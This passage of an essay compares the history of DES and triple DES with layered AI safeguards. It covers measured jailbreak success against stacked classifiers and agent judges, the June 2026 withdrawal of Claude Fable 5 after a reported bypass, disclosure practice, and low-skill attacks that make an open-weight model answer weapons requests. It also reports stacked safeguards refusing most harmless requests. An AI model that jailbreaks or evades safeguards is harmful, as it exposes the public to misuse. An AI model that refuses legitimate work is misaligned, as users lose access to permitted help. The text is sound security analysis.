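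| Correlation ρ | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint miss rate, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it more than ten times as high. One layer that misses 5 per cent provides 4.3 bits. A second would add another 4.3 if it were independent, but adds only 0.9 at a correlation of 0.5. Similarly, the second key in double DES added only one bit.

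The second key in double DES adds little because an attacker can search for each key separately, even though the two are unrelated. By contrast, stacked AI safeguards add little when they share blind spots. Running one classifier three times is an extreme case, because there is no key to change between passes and the result will normally be the same each time.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, including training on human feedback, and listed seven general conditions under which the techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives no value for ρ.

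### Seven safeguards against one attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure the correlation. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open-weight model with weak refusal training:

- a filter for improbable wording and another for unusual tokens
- two probes that read the model's activations at different depths
- a guard model, which is a classifier with 8 billion parameters
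- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a method that queries the model with several slightly altered copies of a request and takes a majority vote

The attacker was an automated search with information about which safeguard was in place. It used a median of 720 candidate prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, and Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated every search three times. Without any safeguard, the search succeeded on 74 per cent of requests. Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference, and the majority vote reduced the success rate to 65 per cent. Only the guard model was strong, reducing it to 3 per cent.

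Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared which requests got past each safeguard. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65. Two separate runs of the attack with no safeguard also correlated, at 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and that difference accounted for 71 per cent of the average correlation among the 15 pairs. The experiment therefore could not show that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond that of the model they protected.

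Those correlations also should not be used in the formula for the joint miss rate, because the formula describes two layers that see the same prompt, and the attacker prepared different prompts for each safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 prompts past every safeguard, two safeguards had a correlation of 1 only because neither blocked any prompts.

Attacking the assembled layers gives a more useful answer. Since the guard model blocked nearly everything, the clearest comparison is for the other six.

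| Six safeguards without the guard model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Predicted by multiplying their separate rates | 14% |
| Predicted from requests that got past every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| No safeguard | 74% |

Multiplication gives such a low figure mainly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. A request that Vicuna refuses anyway counts as a success for every layer. Counting only the requests that got past all six layers when each was tested alone avoided this mistake, but the result was still too optimistic by ten percentage points. The six layers together did about seven points better than the best single layer. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

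Adding layers made the system refuse far more harmless requests. With the guard model alone, it let through 3.0 per cent of attacks and refused 26 per cent of harmless requests. With all seven layers, it let through 2.3 per cent of attacks, a difference that was not statistically significant, and refused 83 per cent of harmless requests. On another set of harmless requests, designed to test for excessive refusals, the full stack refused 398 out of 400. Triple DES, by contrast, only took three times as much computing as DES, and it never prevented a customer from sending a legitimate message.

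The guard model's result also depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second automated attack, in which a language model wrote about 24 candidate prompts per request. It did worse than the first attack against the other six safeguards, but it got past the guard model 19 per cent of the time. The guard model's margin fell from about five bits to a little over two, even though the second attack made a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have kept the right safeguard but badly overestimated its strength.

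Both models Alotaibi and Ahmed tested are small and date from 2023, and most of the safeguards were so weak that the results reveal little about a well-defended commercial system. On the second model, Llama 2, which refuses far more readily, the six-layer stack let through 6.3 per cent of attacks, against a predicted 1.3 per cent. The stack's best single layer let through 5.3 per cent. Their method also works poorly for strong safeguards, because a layer that almost never fails provides too few failures to compare. The correlation between strong safeguards, which matters most to a leading AI company, is therefore the hardest to measure.

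### Layers that work differently

Some combinations do much better. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards for AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. Yang tested the safeguards on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were labelled as ones to block.

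| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |

The last column gives the number of independent layers that would provide the same protection. Yang calculates it by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The rules and the judge together were worth two layers, while the two judges were worth only a little more than one. By a similar count of bits, double DES is worth 1.02 layers and triple DES two.

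The two judges in the table came from the same company, but choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth about 1.3 layers. Improving one layer did not necessarily help either. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20 per cent but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

The better result comes from tests in which nobody was trying to get past the safeguards. Yang points out that somebody familiar with the rules could word a dangerous action so that it triggers none of them. The rules also missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services, which they did not cover. A layer that fails independently of the others can still fail too often to be much use. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but did not have enough data to establish that they were independent. Combining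 them helped much less on another team's collection of risky commands.

Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers for chatbots, where a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. Together with Yang's results, this is reasonable evidence that developers gain more from adding a different kind of layer than from adding another of the same kind. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that using different kinds of layers is not enough if most of them cannot stop the attacker.

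The benefit may also shrink with time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that compared many pairs of AI models and found that more capable models make more correlated errors. If that applies to safeguards, replacing two AI judges with better ones could reduce each judge's misses but make the remaining misses coincide more often. Triple DES does not have this problem, because keys chosen at random stay unrelated.

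### What each stopgap bought

NIST describes triple DES as an "interim replacement", but allowed it for new encryption until the end of 2023. DES users therefore had more than two decades in which they could keep compatible equipment and replace it gradually. In exchange, they accepted slower encryption and, after 2016, strict limits on data volume. This tradeoff suited a bank sending short messages better than a website that could have moved to AES years earlier.

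Stacking gives AI developers some of the same convenience, because they can add a classifier to an existing model without retraining it. The gain in security is much less certain. If two layers each miss 5 per cent of attempts and their misses correlate at 0.5, an attacker making independent attempts needs 38 on average to get past both, compared with 20 for one layer. If the two layers' misses were independent of each other, the attacker would need 400. Nearly doubling the number of attempts is worthwhile if the second layer is cheap and rarely blocks honest users, but it will not make a weak safeguard last for decades.

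Developers can find out which of these figures is more accurate only by having people attack the complete system. They have to repeat the test whenever they change a layer or a new kind of attack appears, whereas the 112-bit figure for triple DES didn't need this kind of retesting.

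## Replacing and withdrawing a broken technique

Triple DES was a stopgap. NIST reviewed DES about every five years, ran the competition that produced its replacement, AES, and set the dates after which federal agencies could no longer use DES or triple DES. No equivalent authority oversees AI safeguards. In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5 out of service three days after its launch because of a reported jailbreak, and the government and Anthropic never agreed on whether the jailbreak mattered.

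### Four reviews of DES

The 1977 standard called for a review within five years. According to a NIST notice from December 1993, the first review ended in September 1983 with the standard unchanged. The notice gives no reason for the decision.

The second review began in March 1987, when the bureau asked government, industry and the public whether DES still protected data adequately. The NSA wanted to stop endorsing the cipher and offered secret algorithms in sealed chips instead. Banks objected that they had built their security around DES and had no adequate alternative. The bureau reaffirmed DES, and in January 1988 it reissued the standard with minor editorial changes.

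NIST opened the third review in September 1992 and, after considering written comments, reaffirmed DES again at the end of 1993. It made one significant change, allowing DES in software as well as hardware. It also warned that the algorithm would be over twenty years old by the next review, in 1998, and that NIST would then consider more secure alternatives. Users therefore had five years' notice that a replacement might be coming, though allowing software also made it easier for new users to adopt DES.

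The fourth review of DES finished late, in October 1999, after four public searches for DES keys. NIST kept DES in the standard only for existing systems and made triple DES the preferred algorithm.

| Review completed | Decision on DES | What outsiders knew about the cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Reaffirmed | Tens of millions of dollars, on paper |
| 1988 | Reaffirmed with editorial changes | Tens of millions of dollars, on paper |
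| 1993 | Reaffirmed, software allowed | $1 million, on paper |
| 1999 | Existing systems only | Under $250,000, built and working |

Five years is a long time between reviews of a technique that weakens steadily. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, an attacker with the same budget can buy about ten times as much of it by the next review. But more frequent reviews might not have changed much, because the strongest argument for keeping DES in 1987 was that people had no replacement. Without one, reviewers may have to approve a technique even if they find it too weak.

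### The competition that produced AES

NIST announced its search for a replacement in January 1997, five months before volunteers first recovered a DES key in public. The formal call for designs followed in September. Candidates had to encrypt 128-bit blocks and accept keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The winner's designers had to let anyone in the world use it royalty-free, and they had to publish the whole design and their reasons for it. IBM had kept some of its reasons for DES's design secret, so people suspected a trap door for nearly twenty years.

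NIST received 21 submissions for a cipher to replace DES. In August 1998 it accepted 15 as complete and invited the public to attack them. Cryptographers broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, on the day its designers presented it, and found weaknesses in several others over the following year. In August 1999 NIST cut the list to five finalists, including one from IBM and one from RSA, and allowed another nine months for public analysis.

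The competition gave skilled people a good reason to look for flaws, since each team improved its chances by breaking a rival's cipher. In machine learning, as Carlini pointed out, the person best placed to test a new defence is often its designer, who would rather not find flaws in it.

Attackers also had a common way of reporting partial success, which was to count the rounds of a cipher they had broken. For Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, the best attack on the version with a 128-bit key reached 7 of its 10 rounds. Attacks on Serpent, another finalist, had reached only about 9 of its 32 rounds. NIST considered all five finalists secure enough and chose Rijndael in October 2000 because it was also fast on everything from smart cards to large computers. The government approved it as AES in November 2001. The attack that Claude Mythos Preview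 sped up in 2026 still covers only 7 rounds.

The whole process took four years and ten months. An AI developer might replace its classifiers several times in that period. To hold a competition, developers would also have to publish their classifiers in full and agree on what counts as a harmful answer. The incentive to attack rival designs would be easier to copy than the rest of the process.

### Withdrawing DES

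In July 2004, NIST proposed withdrawing DES. It received fifteen comments, thirteen of them from companies, other private organisations or individuals. The Federal Register notice *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005) summarises them. Seven comments supported withdrawal, and five accepted that DES was inadequate but raised practical problems such as the lack of a timetable. One industry organisation and two individuals opposed withdrawal, citing their own and others' large investments in DES. Another objection was that the entertainment industry used DES to protect broadcasts and prevent copying.

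In the objections summarised in the notice, no one argued that DES was still secure. NIST replied that DES no longer protected government information adequately. NIST would leave the specification on its website, marked as inadequate, for private organisations that still wanted it. It published AES as a federal standard but triple DES only as a recommendation, to steer people towards AES.

NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) gave agencies two more years to stop using DES. NIST had stopped issuing certificates for new DES products in February 2005. Certified products kept their approval, labelled as temporary, until 19 May 2007, and agencies that used them had to accept the risk. After that date, no agency could use a product whose only approved encryption was DES.

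Federal agencies could therefore use DES legitimately for almost ten years after the first public break. DES was exposed for 33 per cent of its official life if the transition period is included, and 28 per cent if it is not.

### The schedule for triple DES

The 2005 plan allowed triple DES "for the foreseeable future", and the cipher stayed allowed for a little under 19 years. NIST ended its use in stages.

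| Date | Rule for federal agencies |
|---|---|
| End of 2015 | Last date for new encryption with two keys |
| November 2017 | Limit of 8 megabytes of data under one set of three keys |
| March 2019 | Three-key version deprecated |
| End of 2023 | Last date for new encryption with three keys |

In NIST's vocabulary, agencies may still use a deprecated algorithm if they accept the risk, but they may not use a disallowed one. Since 2024 they have been allowed to use triple DES only to decrypt data encrypted earlier. Deprecation gave users almost five years' warning and a firm date, so a bank ordering equipment in 2019 could plan for the change. The drawback is that NIST still allowed new triple-DES encryption for seven years after Bhargavan and Leurent showed that the small block size was a practical problem.

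### Building systems that can change algorithms

Much of the delay came from equipment and software built around a single cipher. Cryptographers use the term crypto-agility for building systems so that people can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything else. A web browser, for example, sends each website a list of the ciphers it supports, and the website picks one. When a cipher fails, the site's operator can stop accepting it without visitors noticing.

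Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another, takes planning. A program has to record which algorithm encrypted each file, and it must not assume that all keys and blocks are the same size. A payment system designed for the 64-bit blocks of DES could not simply switch to the 128-bit blocks of AES. An organisation also has to know where it uses each algorithm, which can take a large bank years to find out.

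Keeping several algorithms available creates a risk, so an agile system has to be able to drop algorithms as well as add them. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made browsers and websites use weak keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s. Both sides supported strong keys but had never disabled the weak ones.

A classifier on a hosted model is far easier to replace than DES ever was, but a developer can't replace the refusal training in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Being able to replace a safeguard easily helps only if a better one is available. DES users eventually had AES, while an AI developer usually has to retrain the same kind of classifier on new examples.

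### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

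The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

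Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told administration officials about it on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter placing both models under export controls, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

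The letter barred every foreign national from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law. Other specialists doubted that the rules covered a model that people use remotely without receiving a copy. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He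 also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier. Anthropic says that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported.

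A week later, Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) described the model as "being restricted again", but the change was in how subscribers paid for it. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, in September.

### How serious the bypass was

The administration was concerned partly about how capable the model was. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none reached the level of Mythos. CyberScoop also reports the argument that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. Someone familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

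Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and one model from China. The company's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only minor, already known flaws, and not the exploit code.

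Anthropic also gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and now runs Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers got the model to do routine defensive work, then needed several manual steps to produce test scripts. She thinks nobody could meaningfully fix this, because a model that refused such work would be worse at repairing software. She adds that attackers would turn to other models, some of them foreign and open-weight, which she expects to match Fable 5 within months.

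Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, so her opinion isn't fully independent, though she also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. More than 80 other security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. She says the colleagues who shared her concern had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders value the model than of how serious the bypass was.

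The published evidence favours Anthropic and Moussouris on whether the bypass released a dangerous ability. If eight other models can produce the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 from the public does little to stop an attacker. The government's worry about what else people might find was reasonable, but the Amazon report could not confirm it. FAR.AI's tests of Fable 5 in June and July found no universal jailbreak, for hacking or anything else.

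The new classifier partly supports Moussouris's prediction. It blocks the reported technique, so a fix was possible, but Anthropic admits that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

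DES stayed in force for almost eight years after a break that nobody disputed, while Fable 5 went out of service about a day after Amazon reported a bypass, even though almost everyone questioned how important the bypass was. The government could act quickly because a single company ran the model and could switch it off, whereas nobody could switch off DES. Being able to switch off a model is useful when a safeguard has failed, but it also means that a mistaken decision takes effect immediately, in this case for what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people.

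### Who decides that a safeguard has failed

Anyone could check whether a break of DES was real, because contestants in RSA Security's challenges either recovered the message or did not. NIST only had to decide how to respond. A jailbreak of an AI model may work on only some requests, or produce harmful answers that are easy to find elsewhere, so people have to agree on how serious the break is before deciding how to respond.

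After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0, which is merely informational, to 4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
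- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first gets an overall rating of zero, whatever its other scores. The assessor may raise the final rating above the calculated level but may not lower it.

Amazon's finding would rate zero under this rule if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work. The company illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that reveals it today rates zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

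Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it also means the jailbreak counts as less serious whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though nobody has fixed it. By contrast, recovering a DES key in 1998 counted as a break no matter how weak other ciphers were.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard in July 2026, lists attacks that every leading model should withstand, based entirely on defences that at least some developers already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that meeting the standard doesn't prove a model secure, but failing it means that people can break the model with techniques its competitors already stop. FAR.AI has no power to enforce the standard for now, but it suggests that governments could require it when they buy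 AI systems.

Governments and companies also run their own tests. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists methods including internal teams, outside red-teamers, access for researchers and rewards for reported flaws. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. It recommends that companies report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Both figures matter because a filter can look strong partly by refusing many harmless requests, as Anthropic's first prototype did.

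### Reporting a jailbreak

Developers can fix only the jailbreaks they know about. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that outsiders who find one often have no good way to report it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so the criticism and the proposed fixes come from people who do such testing.

They found only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any definite route. Both run reward programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which accept selected researchers and require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. The companies grade reports themselves, using criteria researchers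 can't see, and have an interest in grading them low.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work and do not suit these programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also suspect that some companies want to avoid written records of a danger that could later be used against them in court.

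Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking in Fable 5 is much more open, although it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the shutdown, since weapons jailbreaks are no less dangerous than hacking ones.

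They want every developer to accept reports year-round, publish its grading criteria, and require confidentiality only for full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or a set period had passed. They also want companies to routinely share data on jailbreaks and defences.

They propose an independent clearing house for the longer term. It would take in reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish each company's response times. Its model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

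The main argument for secrecy is that anyone can reuse a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, whereas the DES volunteers exposed only a contest message when they announced a key. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument, so they propose a temporary embargo and would keep the full prompts confidential even after it ends.

Permanent secrecy is harder to justify. It prevents customers and governments from learning how often safeguards fail. It also may not keep the jailbreak secret, since frustrated researchers sometimes publish anyway and a dishonest one could sell it. Moussouris, who helped establish coordinated disclosure in the software industry, wrote in July that "security through obscurity is still not the answer". She was criticising guardrails that hide software flaws from defenders, but Kerckhoffs's rule applies equally to a safeguard that works only while nobody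 discusses its weaknesses.

### Rules for reviewing safeguards

Current rules for AI require more frequent reviews than DES had. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to make safeguards robust against jailbreaks and harmful further training. Companies that sign must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is inadequate. They must also update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A new kind of jailbreak can therefore trigger a review at any time, whereas DES was reviewed on a set schedule regardless of what attackers had achieved.

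California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and explain any important change within 30 days. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also promises a yearly review. The framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a review could weaken protection.

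After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards for officials to test. It also says it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which any developer can give the government access up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out, which puts pressure on them to take part.

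None of these rules specifies how badly a safeguard must fail before a developer has to replace it or withdraw the model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it sets no measured threshold either. NIST set no threshold in advance for DES, and it took eight years to act after the first public break. But once NIST acted, every agency knew which products it could buy, which it could keep temporarily, and the date it had to stop using them.

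## Exposure that remains after replacement

NIST's last deadline for DES, in May 2007, applied only to what federal agencies could use from then on. It didn't protect messages somebody had already recorded, and it didn't cover private companies' old equipment or software that would still accept DES if another computer asked for it. The harm still possible after a replacement exists is called residual exposure, and for DES it has lasted longer than the cipher remained officially approved after it was broken. Microsoft removed DES from its newest versions of Windows in September 2025, more than 28 years after volunteers first recovered a key.

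### Messages recorded before the break

An eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted message can store it and wait for the cost of finding the key to fall. Hornquist Astrand and Yu (2012) report in *Deprecate DES, RC4-HMAC-EXP, and Other Weak Cryptographic Algorithms in Kerberos* that in 2006 researchers could find a DES key in under nine days on average, with hardware costing less than €10,000. By 2008 a company was selling a machine, advertised as a way to recover lost keys, that cost less than $15,000 and could find a key in less than a day.

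That machine would find about 1,800 keys if it ran continuously for five years, at roughly $8 each, excluding electricity. Each key decrypts everything encrypted with it, however old. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to have kept large archives of DES traffic, and they don't publish what they hold, so nobody outside them knows how much of it can now be read.

A user can still work out which of their own messages are at risk. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, gives a rule for this. He was writing about quantum computers, but the rule works for any cipher that will eventually fail. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to move to a new cipher, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old one. The data is exposed if

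*x* + *y* > *z*

In Mosca's example, an organisation needs five years of secrecy and expects its encryption to be broken in 15, so it has to finish moving to a replacement in under ten.

A company that used DES might have needed its messages to stay secret for five years (*x*). If it followed the federal timetable, its move to a replacement took 10 years 4 months (*y*), from January 1997, when NIST announced its search for one, to May 2007. The first public break came in June 1997, only five months after the move began (*z*). The sum of *x* and *y* exceeds *z* by 14 years 11 months, which is the length of the period whose messages were exposed, from June 1992, five years before the break, to May 2007.

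| Secrecy needed | Messages exposed | Latest safe date to start moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | June 1996 to May 2007 | February 1986 |
| 5 years | June 1992 to May 2007 | February 1982 |
| 20 years | June 1977 to May 2007 | February 1967 |

If its data had to stay secret for five years, the company should have started moving off DES before the first official review of the standard had finished. If the data had to stay secret for 20 years, the same calculation gives a start date a decade before DES existed, so the company should never have used it.

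These dates depend on who is trying to read the messages. In June 1997, finding a key took thousands of computers and 96 days, so a routine business letter was safe from ordinary eavesdroppers for some years longer, though an intelligence agency may have been able to read it much earlier. A company that switched to triple DES at the start of 2000 would have stopped sending exposed messages seven years sooner, but the switch would not have protected anything it had already sent.

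### Equipment that still uses the old cipher

Payment systems change slowly because a bank has to coordinate its cards, terminals and central computers, and often those of other banks. In 2008 the payment industry was still using triple DES and writing new standards around it, including EMV, the standard for chip cards. NIST's ban on new triple-DES encryption after 2023 covers federal agencies, not private banks. The exposure is modest because card payments involve far too little data for the Sweet32 attack.

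NTLMv1, an old Windows login protocol, is much worse. It uses single DES when a user proves that they know a password, and researchers published weaknesses in it as early as 1999. *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* (Losby, January 2026) reported that consultants at Mandiant, Google's security firm, were still finding it in use at organisations they visited. Losby blames inertia and says nobody had shown those organisations an immediate risk.

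Mandiant therefore published a large set of precomputed data that lets people recover the keys in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. The Electronic Frontier Foundation built its machine in 1998 for much the same reason, to settle whether the danger was real. But attackers can download Mandiant's data too. Losby answers that tools for attacking the protocol had existed for years, though they required expensive hardware or sending sensitive data to an outside service. That is a fair defence after more than two decades of warnings, but a hospital that can't replace its old systems this year remains exposed.

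Microsoft has removed NTLMv1 from recent versions of Windows, but parts of its cryptography survive in some Wi-Fi, Ethernet and VPN logins. Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025) explains how the company is restricting these remaining uses. From August 2025, Windows began recording each use without blocking it, so administrators could find what depended on the old cryptography. An update on 13 October 2026 made blocking the default on computers that lack a stronger protection and whose administrators have not chosen a setting. Administrators can still allow the old cryptography as a temporary exception, which could last for years because Microsoft has no current plans to remove that option.

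### Protocols that still accept it

A computer that normally uses a modern cipher can still be vulnerable if it accepts an old one at another computer's request. Kerberos, which many companies use to log people in to their networks, allowed this for decades. Its 1993 specification supported only DES. The revision published in July 2005, two months after NIST withdrew DES, still listed one form of DES as recommended.

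| Date | What happened to DES in Kerberos | Time since the first public break |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | New specification still recommends a form of it | 8 years 1 month |
| October 2009 | Windows 7 has it switched off by default | 12 years 4 months |
| July 2012 | Internet standards body advises against any use | 15 years 1 month |
| September 2025 | Microsoft removes it from the newest Windows versions | 28 years 3 months |

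DES stayed available in Windows for 25 years because a few old programs used it, though hardly anyone needed it for most of that time. Khare (2025), in *Removal of DES in Kerberos for Windows Server and Client*, says that Windows computers never used DES by default to log in to one another. Microsoft included it in Windows 2000 to make Windows work with other companies' products, and the only major use Microsoft knows of is in old versions of Java, a programming platform.

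Even the 2025 removal was partial, covering only Windows Server 2025 and recent versions of Windows 11. Administrators can still switch DES on in older versions. STIG Viewer's *Windows Server 2025 Kerberos encryption types must be configured* (2026), a rule from a security guide, still requires administrators to forbid DES on Windows Server 2025, even though an update has removed it from that version.

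Ciphers used in place of DES can also remain in use after they are judged too weak. Hornquist Astrand and Yu advised against DES in 2012 but did not discourage RC4, another weak cipher, because older versions of Windows had no other option. They expected those versions to be in use until at least 2015. *Deprecate Triple-DES (3DES) and RC4 in Kerberos* (Kaduk and Short, 2018) advised against both RC4 and triple DES, so an organisation that had moved from DES to triple DES in 2012 had to move again six years later. As of January 2026, Microsoft still had no plans to remove RC4 from Windows (Microsoft, 2026).

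### Answers and watermarks that stay in circulation

Developers of hosted chatbots can avoid most of this exposure by replacing a classifier for every user at once, but they cannot take back the answers that the old classifier let through.

Those answers resemble recorded DES messages, but some of them stay dangerous for much longer. A card number in an old message is worthless once the card has expired, and instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value once people have installed the fix, but instructions for making a nerve agent remain dangerous indefinitely. In Mosca's terms, *x* is then unlimited and no repair is fast enough, so the developer has to keep the number of such answers close to zero from the start. Unlike a bank that used DES, which had no way of knowing who had recorded its messages, a developer that keeps logs may be able to find out who received a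 dangerous answer and warn the authorities.

Watermarks create a problem more like the one in Kerberos. Detectors have to keep accepting an old key, so someone who has stolen it can keep forging the mark after the owner has switched to a new one. Dropping the old key stops the forgeries but also makes years of genuine marks unreadable. An independent record of when a file first appeared would let the detector's owner accept marks made with the old key only on files older than the theft, but few files come with such a record.

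### Released models cannot be patched

Open-weight models combine the worst features of these cases. The developer cannot recall the copies, and each copy is a working system that its owner can keep using without permission. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists what a developer permanently gives up on release: the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards on existing copies, control access and withdraw the model.

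DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, is a recent example. In *Security Stress Test*, an assessment for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested its safeguards with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but under three kinds of attack that needed little skill, it answered 98 to 100 per cent of the requests in every domain. The attacks took an estimated 15 to 150 minutes of work, or $50 to $500 at $200 an hour. They left nearly all of the model's ability in biology, chemistry and programming intact.

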